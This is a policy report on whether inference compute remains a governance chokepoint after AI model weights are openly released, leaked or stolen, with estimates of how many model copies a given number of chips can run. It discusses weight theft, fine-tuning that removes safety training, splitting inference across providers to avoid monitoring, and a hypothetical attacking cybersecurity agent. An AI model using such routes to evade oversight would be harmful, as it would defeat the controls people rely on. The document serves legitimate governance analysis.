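# Inference compute as a control point after AI model weights have spread

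## Model weights, inference and what makes a chokepoint

Inference compute is the chip time that a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model uses to produce output. People who work on AI governance (the rules and institutions that steer the technology) are interested in chips as a point of control, mostly because building an advanced model takes so many of them. Running a finished model also takes chips, which matters most when the developer has published the model or someone has leaked or stolen it. Nobody can then recall the model, but whoever holds it still needs hardware to use it.

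### What a model is and what it takes to run one

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on a huge set of numbers. Training uses large amounts of data to adjust these numbers gradually until the network does well at a task such as predicting the next piece of a text. The finished numbers are the model's weights, or parameters. The weights and the code to run them make up the model.

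A current example is Ergo, an open-weight model that Amazon released on 1 December 2026. Anyone may download its 1.1 trillion weights and run them on their own hardware. eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* lists the download at 2.22 terabytes in the most precise version, which uses two bytes per weight, and at 626 gigabytes in the most compact one, which rounds each weight to roughly half a byte. Copying the compact version over a connection of one gigabit per second takes less than an hour and a half.

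Inference is running a trained model, as opposed to training it. A language model reads and writes in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. It computes one token, adds it to the text so far, and repeats the computation for the next, so a long answer uses more chip time than a short one. Prices also rise with the number of tokens. Amazon's cloud service charges $1 per million tokens that Ergo reads and $3 per million that it writes, according to Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model*. A company that runs Ergo itself pays for servers instead.

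Ergo's designers kept the cost per token down by splitting each layer of the network into 256 "experts". Eight of them, plus one that is always on, handle any given token, as Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* explains, so only about 55 billion of the 1.1 trillion weights do any work at a time. The rest still have to sit in memory, since the next token may need them. This puts a floor under the hardware. The minimum deployment is the smallest set of hardware that can hold a given model and run it at a usable speed, and for the compact version of Ergo Mint puts it at four GB300s, a data-center chip of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The most precise version needs sixteen chips. (These figures come from the documentation of SGLang, a program for running models on servers. At the launch Amazon gave none of its own.)

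A copy is one running instance of a model, working on its own stream of tasks. Many copies can share the same hardware and one loaded set of weights, so a second copy doesn't need a second download or, within limits, more chips. An agent is a copy with access to tools and memory that pursues a task over many steps without a person directing each step. Amazon (2026) designed Ergo for this sort of work and advertises that it can explore a problem, check its results and stop once the task is complete. In the company's own software-engineering test, Ergo took an average of 14.3 minutes per task and cost $1.41. Independent testers had not confirmed those numbers at launch.

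Whoever has chips can also use them to get better answers instead of running more copies. Large 4, a trillion-parameter open-weight model from the French company Mistral, has three reasoning modes, ranging from one for simple tasks to one for hard problems that take many steps, the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Мistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). Another method is to run many copies on the same question and pick the best result. Both are forms of inference scaling, which means improving a model's results by using more inference compute on each task. The number of copies that a given stock of chips can run therefore depends on how much compute the owner uses for each task.

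### How weights get out

Weights spread through open release, leak or theft. In an open release, the developer publishes the weights. Ergo's license lets users run, modify and redistribute the model, including in commercial products, subject to an acceptable use policy, according to Shivam (2026), in *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. In a leak, someone the developer trusted with the weights passes them on. In a theft, an outsider breaks in and takes them, or a spy on the staff carries them out. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) raises concerns about theft, using the example of GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI never published. It notes that the thieves might be criminal enterprises or hostile states, which legal penalties do little to restrain.

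Who ends up with the model depends on how its weights spread. An open release makes them available to everyone at once. A state that steals weights has good reason to keep them to itself, and it may well have its own data centers.

In all three cases the developer loses the controls it has when the model runs on its own servers, where it can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Mistral warns that its server safeguards do not come with the weights of Large 4, and that anyone who hosts the model must build their own. The weights do keep some protection, because developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses an average of 96.6% of them across three standard tests, the highest rate among open models by the company's count. But Sastry and colleagues note that changes made after training can make a model less safe while needing little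 compute. Anyone who holds the weights can make such changes, and the acceptable use policy only restrains people who care about breaking it.

### A file and a machine

An old distinction in economics describes the difference between weights and chips. A good is rivalrous if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. A published file is neither, because copying it costs almost nothing and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies people have downloaded. Sastry and colleagues borrow the term "copy problem" for this. Societies try to restrict information through intellectual property law, contracts and criminal penalties, but these work poorly across borders. The paper gives the example of the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to control in the 1970s.

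A chip is both rivalrous and excludable. It can perform only so many operations per second, and those used by one person are not available to another. Anyone who wants to use chips must own or rent them, and whoever physically holds them can cut a user off, even if only by unplugging the network cable or the power cord. Hackers can sometimes steal time on other people's machines, but the owner can remove them after noticing the intrusion.

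The cost of inference also rises in proportion to use, while the cost of copying barely rises. Ten thousand downloads of Ergo cost hardly more than one, but ten thousand software tasks at Amazon's reported average cost about $14,100.

Chips can also run short, unlike model weights, which anyone who has them can copy. In comments to investors that leaked in July 2026, Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's AI chips to train a leading model and that Huawei could give him 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. That left DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights for anyone to take, 184,000 chips short.

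### Four properties

In this report, a chokepoint is a stage that an activity must pass through and that a few parties can watch or close. Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power meets the second condition unusually well because of four properties.

AI compute is detectable because large AI systems use thousands of specialized chips in buildings that draw a great deal of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip when the paper appeared, needs more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Satellite images reveal most such buildings, but they do not show what the chips are computing.

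Excludability is the property just described. An owner can grant or refuse the use of a chip, user by user and job by job.

Quantifiability means that officials can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections. Regulators can then set a threshold, and inspectors can check whether a company exceeds it. Human talent is just as necessary to AI but can't be measured in a comparable way.

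The last property is a concentrated supply chain. In 2024 the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-center graphics chips, the kind that most AI runs on. New suppliers take years and billions of dollars to establish, so a government that wants to influence who gets chips can start with a short list of companies.

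Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties. They rate a trained model "low" for detectability and quantifiability, "medium" for excludability and "high" for concentration of supply. The last two ratings make sense for a model kept only on its developer's servers, since few organizations can build one and the developer decides who can use it. Neither rating seems to hold once the weights are public.

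### Why training came first

The paper applies these properties mainly to training, although its definition of detectability also mentions large-scale deployment. It proposes, for example, that cloud companies report large training runs to regulators and that several parties consent before a risky run can start. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a shorter summary by some of the same researchers (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues), introduces detectability only through training, which takes tens of thousands of advanced chips that nobody can buy or use inconspicuously. US policy also focused on training. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the government of any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a threshold that no publicly known model had reached when Sastry and colleagues wrote. President Trump revoked the order in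 January 2025.

There were good reasons to start with training. Training compute is a rough but reasonable guide to what a general-purpose model will be able to do. For notable models, it has grown by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, doubling about every six months. Only a few organizations could afford to keep up, so a regulator would have had few to watch. Training also happens before there are any weights to copy. A government has its best chance to inspect or prevent a dangerous model while the developer is still planning it and ordering large numbers of chips.

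For the same reason, tighter control of training chips can delay the next model but does nothing about one that has already been released. The developer pays for the training run once, and the file contains the result, so anyone who downloads Ergo gets the product of Amazon's large clusters without needing a cluster of that size. This situation is neither rare nor confined to weak systems. *Open-weight models*, a collection of work by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months in the first part of 2026.

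### What is left to control

A residual chokepoint is one that still works after an earlier one has failed. Here the earlier chokepoint is control of the weights, and the candidate to replace it is inference compute. Inference compute clearly meets half of the definition, because anyone who holds the weights, whether a hospital, a criminal gang or an army, needs chip time for every token the model generates. Inference takes up most of the world's AI computing, according to Sastry and colleagues, who cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud division that it made up 90% of the division's workload.

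The other half, that a few parties can watch or close the stage, is less certain. Some of the four properties carry over from training. An owner can refuse the use of a chip for inference as easily as for training, and the chip is no harder to count. The supply chain is also the same, although its concentration gives a government more say over chips that manufacturers have yet to sell than over those they have already sold. Detectability is harder to carry over because it depends on scale. A cluster that draws 25 megawatts is conspicuous, but four GB300s fit in a single server cabinet, and Sastry and colleagues concede that compute governance is weaker against small deployments when the weights are easy to get. The question is whether the need for chips to run a model still gives anyone some control over its use, and if so, who has that control and over which uses.

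The answer also depends on the aim. One aim is nonproliferation, which means keeping a dangerous capability from spreading. This is Transformer's aim when it warns that open weights could put such capabilities in the hands of non-state actors and calls for export controls on advanced chips. Another is resilience, which means accepting that the capability will spread and preparing society to withstand it, for example by directing computing power toward defense against the misuse of AI, one of the options Heim and colleagues describe. Once the weights are public, nonproliferation in the strict sense has failed, and controlling chips can at most limit how much people use them.

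## The argument that running many copies matters more than holding the weights

The argument for inference compute as a control point is that if a harm takes a great deal of inference, chip owners may be able to limit it even after the model's developer has lost control of the model. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes a model's release from people's access to it, and notes that the scale of access affects how well anyone can manage the risks.

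### Four premises

The argument has four premises:

1. The scale premise: the harm in question grows with the amount of inference.
2. The hardware premise: inference on that scale needs data-center chips.
3. The recognition premise: the owners of those chips can recognize the harmful user and refuse service.
4. The cost premise: they can do so at a cost worth paying.

If all four are true, control of data-center chips limits the harm even when anyone can get the weights.

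The scale premise is false for any harm that requires only one good answer. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a model that designs a new pathogen. The design is information that people can share as easily as the weights, so the damage does not depend on how much chip time was used to produce the design. A self-spreading computer virus is similar. The premise better fits harms that depend on volume, such as flooding a forum with fake posts.

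The hardware premise fails if home or office machines can run enough inference to cause harm, and falling inference prices make that more likely. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues did not expect phones and similar devices to be suitable for the most powerful models. They also doubted that any single actor could control most of the inference capacity in such devices, because it is so dispersed. So if small devices do become good enough, there is no other chokepoint to replace the data center.

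The recognition premise can fail in several ways. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that the developer of a released model has no central point from which to observe its use. The argument therefore relies on the chip owner to watch for harmful use, but sometimes the owner is the harmful user. An owner who rents out bare machines may see little of what runs on them. A harmful job can also look like an ordinary one, and a user can split it across many accounts.

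In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules at the inference stage. Fifteen rely on technology that large providers already use commercially, but none of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings apply to major commercial providers, and Ansari treats open-weight models on people's own hardware as a gap in coverage. One finding does favor the chip owner. Controls on the platform around a model can survive fine-tuning, a short round of extra training that can strip out the controls inside the model.

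The cost premise is false if the control does more harm than it prevents. A customer who trains a large model commits to a long job and is easy to identify, whereas inference requests arrive in huge numbers, many of them from software. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries also intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not. This puts the cost premise in tension with the recognition premise, because an owner who inspects everyone's work more closely can catch more harmful users but also spends more money and intrudes further on privacy.

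The conclusion needs all four premises. Suppose a criminal group rents data-center chips to write a million personalized scam messages. The harm grows with inference, and the group needs the chips. But the group still escapes control if its requests look like a marketing firm's, or if telling them apart requires reading every customer's messages. The premises can also be true of one harm and false of another, so the argument may apply to mass fraud but not to pathogen design.

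Some researchers reject the idea of a fallback altogether. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that monitoring inference is difficult because it has to cover every instance. The paper therefore proposes confining the weights to a few data centers under very strong security, which it says may be the only chance to monitor inference at all. If this is right, losing control of the weights also means losing control of inference. Much of this disagreement comes from a difference in aims. One hidden copy is enough to defeat an effort to verify that nobody is running a forbidden model, while a limit on mass use can tolerate a few.

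### Ord's case that weights are losing importance

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, makes a conditional argument that chips will matter more relative to weights. For years developers improved their models mainly by putting more compute into pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), Ord asks what follows if pre-training levels off and most further gains come from inference scaling while customers use the model.

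The same chips can therefore handle fewer tasks. If each task uses 100 times as much compute, they can handle only 1% as many a day. Ord starts from an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that the chips used to train a leading model can afterwards run "millions" of copies. He compares a model that owes its ability to pre-training with an equally capable one that uses 100 times as much compute per task. If the chips could run two million copies of the first, they could run only 20,000 of the second, or two million working a hundred times more slowly.

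Ord also offers a rule of thumb for what the extra inference buys, measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

By this rule, 100 times more inference (two orders of magnitude) is worth about 25 times more pre-training (1.4 orders of magnitude). The developer pays for pre-training once, though a bigger model also costs somewhat more to run. The user pays the full cost of inference scaling on every task. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 wrote as much text as the entire Encyclopedia Britannica to solve a puzzle his ten-year-old could do in a couple of minutes.

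If pre-training has leveled off, stealing the weights saves a thief only the cost of training a model at that level, which Ord estimates falls about fourfold per year. The thief still has to pay for inference. For anyone who wants to use the model as widely as the leading developers do, inference would be most of the total cost and far more than the training cost they avoided.

Open-weight models matter less for the same reason. If a published model performs well only with vast amounts of inference, its users have to supply most of the compute, which Ord called "bring your own compute" in the 80,000 Hours interview. Such a model is less useful and, he argues, less dangerous in the wrong hands. Amodei (2026) wrote in a statement for Anthropic that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "don't cost anything besides the compute needed to run them", but in Ord's scenario that compute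 is nearly the whole cost.

In this argument, the value of weights is the money they save. That measure is sensible for a company, but it omits part of what a criminal wants. A criminal who could buy the same answers from the developer at a similar price may still prefer to hold the weights, because the developer filters requests and closes accounts. Inference costs limit how many tasks the criminal can afford, but they do not reduce this advantage.

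### The exception, and the word "somewhat"

Ord (2025) published a more cautious revision, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, in October. In it, he writes that inference scaling would "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights and "somewhat" reduce the benefits and risks of open-weight models. The February text had no such qualifier. He also raised the level at which he supposed pre-trained models would plateau, from near GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, to about GPT-5, which OpenAI had released two months before the revision.

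The more important change is an exception for actors who don't need to run a model at scale because they want very good results on only a handful of tasks. Ord's example is getting information that would help someone obtain chemical or biological weapons. With more inference, a model that falls short at ordinary settings may reach the level these actors need. More models then become dangerous, including some that are already public. The February text had raised the possibility of using many times more inference on a few important tasks, but only as a problem for legal thresholds on training compute, not in connection with stolen or published weights.

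In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord considered a related worry, that an actor with a lot of compute could turn modest open weights into something far more powerful. He was unsure how much this mattered, because such an actor could have trained its own model. That reply works against someone who wants to run the boosted model all day, but much less well against someone who wants a few answers, as Ord's own example in the same interview shows. In it, a model trained on 10 trillion words uses a million times the normal inference on a single request. If the normal answer is 1,000 words long, the boosted one takes a billion, a ten-thousandth of the number the model was trained on. At the $3 per million tokens that Amazon charges for Ergo's output, a billion tokens cost $3,000.

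Today's methods could probably not make good use of all those tokens. Ord writes in both versions of his text that inference scaling often reaches a plateau that takes substantial research to get past, however much compute is added. But the limit has been moving. OpenAI showed o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

The revised text also weakens the recognition premise. More companies can supply inference than can host a giant training run, because inference doesn't need all its chips in one place. Ord concludes that know-your-customer rules (which make providers establish who their customers are), data-center monitoring and chip export controls will probably become less effective at controlling the spread of AI. He was a little more hopeful in the interview, where he said that cloud companies own many of the chips, so governments might still have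 some control over dangerous uses if they know where the chips are and customer checks apply. His argument establishes that large-scale users need a lot of chips, but not that anyone can stop them from getting those chips.

### Has pre-training leveled off?

Ord's conclusion about weights depends on the plateau, because if new weights keep improving at a given level of inference, each new release or theft gives the recipient abilities that they could not have got by running an older model for longer. The October text already treats the evidence as mixed. Its main example is Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, which used about 10<sup>26</sup> operations in the later stages of training without a clear improvement in performance. Ord calls this support "inconclusive".

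Events in 2026 make a plateau at the GPT-5 level look doubtful. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Interconnects' *Kimi K3* ranked it third for peak performance, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. According to Interconnects, Chinese developers have much less compute than their American rivals but can devote a larger share of it to training because AI adoption started later in China. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* notes that the UK AI Security Institute found open-weight models trail the frontier by a few months in cybersecurity. Epoch AI similarly estimates an overall lag of four months.

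The reaction to Kimi K3 suggests that few people in the industry believe model weights have stopped improving. US officials considered restricting Chinese open-weight models, and Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter against restrictions on open weights. If weights had stopped improving, a year-old download would be nearly as good as a new one for anyone with enough chips.

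This evidence doesn't settle the matter, because a ranking by peak performance combines the effects of weights and inference. A clean test would give old and new weights the same amount of inference on the same tasks. Weights and inference could also both be growing in importance, which seems the most likely reading of 2026. Leading models use a lot of inference, and their weights still carry new abilities. If so, Ord is right that running a model at scale is expensive, but his claim that theft and open release matter less is much weaker. Better weights also get more performance from each chip, which weakens the hardware premise.

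### More copies or longer reasoning

A chip owner can use a fixed amount of compute to run more copies or to let each copy reason for longer, and the two uses have different consequences for control. The table illustrates the amounts using the cost of software tasks on Ergo, starting from Amazon's own average of $1.41 per task and assuming that cost rises in proportion to the amount of inference.

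| Number of tasks | At Ergo's reported average | With 100 times the inference per task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $14.10 | $1,410 |
| 10,000 | $14,100 | $1.41 million |
| 1 million | $1.41 million | $141 million |

Chip time rises in direct proportion to the number of copies. An actor whose plan depends on a million tasks needs many chips, and losing half of them halves the operation. Running many copies is the use of inference compute that supports the chokepoint argument.

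If every task needs longer reasoning, mass use becomes much more expensive, as the bottom row of the table shows, and control over chips becomes more powerful. But for someone with only ten tasks, the bill after a hundredfold increase is still less than the price of a good laptop, which is too small for any provider to notice. Longer reasoning therefore weakens control over chips against rare, high-value use, where it also makes more models good enough.

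The number of models on that list depends on how far inference can make up for weaker weights. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which it has. One technique, which runs a model repeatedly and combines its attempts, let a four-billion-weight version of the Chinese open-weight model Qwen3 match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Ergo has 275 times as many weights as that version of Qwen3. In another case, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Almost any user could easily run that much extra inference.

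Goemans and colleagues take seriously the objection that the underlying model still limits what extra inference can achieve. Inference scaling did little for earlier models and became effective only after developers used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to make models better at long reasoning. Many of the best-known systems built around language models also used leading models or ones close to them. They reply that the frontier may keep its lead while the ordinary level of capability rises, which lets more people reach dangerous results. This reply works if danger begins at a fixed level of ability, but it is weaker for contests such as cyberattack and defense, where the outcome often depends on how the attacker's model compares with the defender's.

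### Capability as a joint product

Caparelli Piochi writes in *The Inference Gap*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, that when a model reasons at length, its capability depends on both the weights and the inference configuration. The configuration includes settings such as how long the model may reason and how many attempts it gets. The "inference gap" is the difference between what regulators expect based on training compute and what the deployed system can do.

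The main example is DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, roughly a third of the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. R1 nevertheless matched the performance that OpenAI had reported for o1. This shows that a model below the legal threshold can reach a high level, but because o1 also reasons at length before answering, the comparison doesn't isolate how much of R1's performance came from inference. A more direct result in the paper is that smaller models with extended reasoning can outperform models fourteen times their size at standard settings.

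*The Inference Gap* also identifies a problem with safety tests. A developer may find a model harmless when testing it with a fixed amount of inference, but someone else may then run it with far more. Agents widen this difference because a single task can involve hundreds of calls to the model, each with long reasoning, and total inference can far exceed the compute used in training. Caparelli Piochi describes a hypothetical cybersecurity agent whose underlying model scores below the danger level in a standard test. With tools to run code and search the web, the agent can map a target's weak points, try attacks and look up newly disclosed flaws.

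Two of the proposed reforms concern inference directly. Developers would test for dangerous capabilities at the largest inference budget available at deployment, and providers would declare the maximum reasoning budget for each call. The declaration would apply only where a provider controls the infrastructure. For open-weight models, Caparelli Piochi suggests disclosure in the model card, the document published with a model. Readers could learn from the card what a model might do with more inference, but disclosure wouldn't limit how much inference a user can buy.

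If capability depends on both weights and compute, running many copies cannot always matter more than holding the weights. Whether weights or chips limit an actor depends on what it already has. After an open release, everyone has the weights, so who can do the most with them depends on compute. But for a state with large data centers and poor models, stealing better weights could be very valuable.

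### What was conceded in 2024

Sastry and colleagues saw that controls on deployment were weak before most of this evidence existed, and argued that governments must therefore also regulate how companies develop models. They wrote that a single copy runs on relatively little compute, so it is extremely difficult to find the computers running copies of a given model. They added in a footnote that although inference takes up most AI computing, one user can do a large amount of it with far less compute than training takes. People can also compress a model, or train a smaller one to imitate it, so that it runs on a wider range of hardware.

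They nonetheless keep a role for compute governance, which can help detect which actors have or use the largest inference capacities. They say this "may correlate with various risks and opportunities". This claim about visibility is much weaker than the recognition premise. A busy customer-service company, a laboratory that runs thousands of attempts at one mathematical problem and the operator of a large population of hostile agents might all use the same amount of chip time. A regulator could use a list of the largest users to decide whom to question, but not to identify which of them is dangerous.

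Such a list is useful only if nobody can assemble a large capacity from many small sets of chips without being noticed. That is harder to rule out for inference than for training, because training works best with the chips close together, while separate copies of a model can run in different buildings on chips rented from different companies.

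## How many copies a given number of chips can run

A regulator who learns that somebody has 1,000 chips still has to work out how many copies of a model those chips can run. That number depends on the size of the model, the memory and speed of the chips, and how much text each copy reads and writes. Mistral's Large 4 is a good example because anyone can check the figures. Its weights have been on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, since 29 October 2026, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

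### Fitting the weights into memory

The minimum deployment depends mainly on how much space the weights take up:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters. The main version stores each parameter in 8 bits, or one byte, so the weights take up about 1.05 terabytes. A common type of server has eight Nvidia H200 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,128 gigabytes in all. The weights alone would fill 93% of that.

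The remaining memory is not enough, because each copy also needs room for its KV cache. The cache stores intermediate results for every token the model has processed, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for the next one, and it grows with the length of the text. The technology blog Digital Matters reports in its hardware guide, *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026), that vLLM, a program for running models on servers, therefore spreads the 8-bit version over two H200 servers. A single server is enough if it has eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, which have 2.1 terabytes of memory between them.

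Rounding the weights more coarsely lowers the minimum deployment. At 4 bits per parameter the formula gives 525 gigabytes. Mistral's own 4-bit file is 610 gigabytes, because only the experts are at 4 bits and the other layers stay at 8. The same happened when Nvidia compressed Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters, from 16 bits to 4. The file shrank from 1,121 gigabytes to 352, a factor of 3.2 instead of 4, since some layers lose too much accuracy at low precision. Mistral asks for four B200 or B300 chips to run the 4-bit version of Large 4, as Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4*. (Other people have made 2-bit files that fit on a desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, but nobody has published a measurement of how much quality they lose.)

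Other open-weight models need more or less than this. For Large 4's predecessor, which has 675 billion parameters, vLLM's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* recommends eight H200s at 8 bits or four B200s at 4 bits. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up at least 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits, which is more than eight H200s can hold. The minimum deployment for most leading open-weight models is therefore between a few chips and two servers.

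### The top speed for one user

Like Ergo, Large 4 uses only some of its parameters for each token. In each layer that has experts, it uses four of the 128, plus a shared one. Mistral AI counts 52 billion active parameters. Another published figure, 49 billion, leaves out the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back, according to CodeReport Global's *Mistral Large 4 Setup* (2026). The calculations below use 49 billion.

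Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so

operations per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

For Large 4 this comes to 98 billion operations per token, plus some for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) says a rack of 72 GB200s, which are also Blackwell chips, can perform 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, or 10 quadrillion per chip. If arithmetic were the only limit, one chip could process about 102,000 tokens per second.

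In practice, a chip that writes text for one user spends most of its time waiting for data. To produce a token, it has to read every active weight from memory, and it has to do so again for the next token. This gives a second limit:

top speed for one user = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights read per token

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from its memory per second, and for a GB200 it is 8 terabytes. At one byte per parameter, Large 4's active weights take up 49 gigabytes, so one chip's bandwidth allows 163 tokens per second. Eight chips that each read their share of the weights at the same time could in theory reach 1,300.

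Real systems are much slower. Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, a predecessor of Kimi K3. The formulas fit best when they assumed that chips achieve 30% of their stated bandwidth and lose another 5 milliseconds per token to communication and other delays. Under those assumptions, eight chips would generate about 130 tokens per second for a single user of Large 4, or 16 to 17 per chip, which is a tiny fraction of what each chip's arithmetic units could process.

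### Batching

Operators avoid most of this waste by batching, which means processing many users' requests together. The server reads a weight from memory once and applies it to every request in the batch. In models with experts, different requests need different experts. A server with a single user therefore reads only the active experts at each step. With more than about 100 users, it reads nearly the whole model at each step, but still only once for all of them.

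Epoch AI works through the effect for Kimi K2.6, which has 1 trillion parameters and 32 billion active ones, on a rack of 72 GB200s. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. Before any allowance for inefficiencies, the time to serve a batch of B users is about

869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

Almost all of the 869 milliseconds goes to reading the weights a thousand times, once for each token of the answer. Each additional user adds only half a millisecond, mostly for reading that user's cache. Going from 100 to 800 users therefore lengthens the batch by only 38%, from 919 to 1,269 milliseconds, and raises the rack's output from about 109,000 to about 630,000 tokens per second.

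This stops at about 870 users. Beyond that, arithmetic takes longer than reading from memory, the time is 1.5 × B milliseconds, and a larger batch only makes everyone wait longer. Most of the arithmetic comes from the users' input. The server has the whole input at the start and can process its tokens in parallel, which keeps the arithmetic units busy, but it has to write the output one token at a time. Operators therefore have the server process one batch's input while it writes another's output.

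Longer inputs reduce the benefit of batching. At 25,000 tokens of input, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at 130 users instead of 870.

In speculative decoding, another common technique, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those that match its own choices. Epoch AI estimates that this triples the speed of writing at a given batch size and raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2 once the time for reading input is counted.

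Batching is the main reason a data center produces tokens much more cheaply than a machine serving one user. Both have to hold the model's weights in memory and read them for each step, but the data center serves hundreds of users with the same copy and the same reads. A person running a large model alone can't do this, however good their chips are, unless they have hundreds of tasks to run at once.

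### From chips to copies

With batching, the useful measure of a chip is its throughput, the number of tokens it writes per second for all users together. The number of copies is then

copies = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per copy

If 1,000 chips each write 2,000 tokens per second and each copy needs 50 tokens per second, the chips can run 1,000 × 2,000 ÷ 50 = 40,000 copies. This assumes that every copy writes without a break. Copies that spend part of their time waiting for a website or a program need fewer chips. Fifty tokens per second is fairly generous, since Epoch AI takes 35 as the minimum that users will accept.

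On a server with eight chips, the assumption means running 320 copies at once. Epoch AI's efficiency figures allow a rough check of this. Suppose the chips have the same bandwidth as a GB200 and Large 4's cache is as compact as that of Kimi K2.6. With 320 short requests in the batch, the server has to read about 1.05 terabytes of weights and 90 gigabytes of cache per step, which takes 64 milliseconds including delays. That is about 16 steps per second, which speculative decoding could turn into about 47 tokens per second for each copy. So 2,000 tokens per second per chip is plausible for short requests, even on a single server. Large racks do better because each chip has to read a smaller share of the weights.

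### How much the estimate varies

Published measurements for similar models are mostly higher. Nvidia's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能* ("Inference performance of data-center deep learning") lists results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark. A server with eight B200s ran DeepSeek-R1, also a mixture-of-experts model, at 51,693 tokens per second, or about 6,500 per chip. However, the benchmark allowed up to 80 milliseconds per token, so each user might get as few as 12.5 tokens per second. Giving each user 50 tokens per second would require smaller batches, which would lower throughput.

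A model without experts produces far fewer tokens per second, since all its parameters are active for every token. On the same number of B200s, Llama 3.1 405B generated 1,350 tokens per second, or about 170 per chip, even with no limit on waiting times. Part of the gap arises because the test used long documents.

Input length matters just as much for mixture-of-experts models. Epoch AI estimates the total output of 3.46 million Blackwell chips running Kimi K2.6 at three input lengths. Dividing by the number of chips gives the throughput per chip. The table uses these figures and Nvidia's to estimate how many copies 1,000 chips can run if each copy generates 50 tokens per second.

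| Basis | Tokens per second per chip | Copies on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption in the example | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| Nvidia, DeepSeek-R1 | 6,500 | 130,000 |
| Epoch AI, Kimi K2.6, 8,000 tokens of input | 5,800 | 116,000 |
| Epoch AI, Kimi K2.6, 25,000 tokens of input | 1,700 | 34,000 |
| Nvidia, Llama 3.1 405B | 170 | 3,400 |
| Epoch AI, Kimi K2.6, 128,000 tokens of input | 145 | 2,900 |

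Epoch AI chose 25,000 tokens because that is about the average input for coding agents, though long coding sessions can reach several hundred thousand. The example's figure of 40,000 copies is therefore too low for chatbots with short conversations and probably too high for agents. Large 4 also has about 50% more active parameters than Kimi K2.6, which lowers its throughput further.

Epoch AI's long-input figures may be too pessimistic because they assume each request is new. An agent usually sends the same text again with a little added, so the server can reuse the cache from the previous request. Mistral charges $0.07 per million tokens for cached input and $0.70 for fresh input, which suggests that reuse saves a lot of computation.

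The number of copies also depends on the model. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* lists 104 billion active parameters for Kimi K3 and 18 billion for GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. If throughput falls in proportion to active parameters, which is only roughly true, the chips that run 40,000 copies of Large 4 could run about 19,000 of Kimi K3 or 109,000 of GLM-5.3-Flash. GLM-5.3-Flash is not obviously worse than Large 4 despite being smaller, since it scored 42 on a general index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 38 for the preview version of Large 4. A chip count is therefore a poor guide to how many capable copies someone can run unless one also knows which model they are using.

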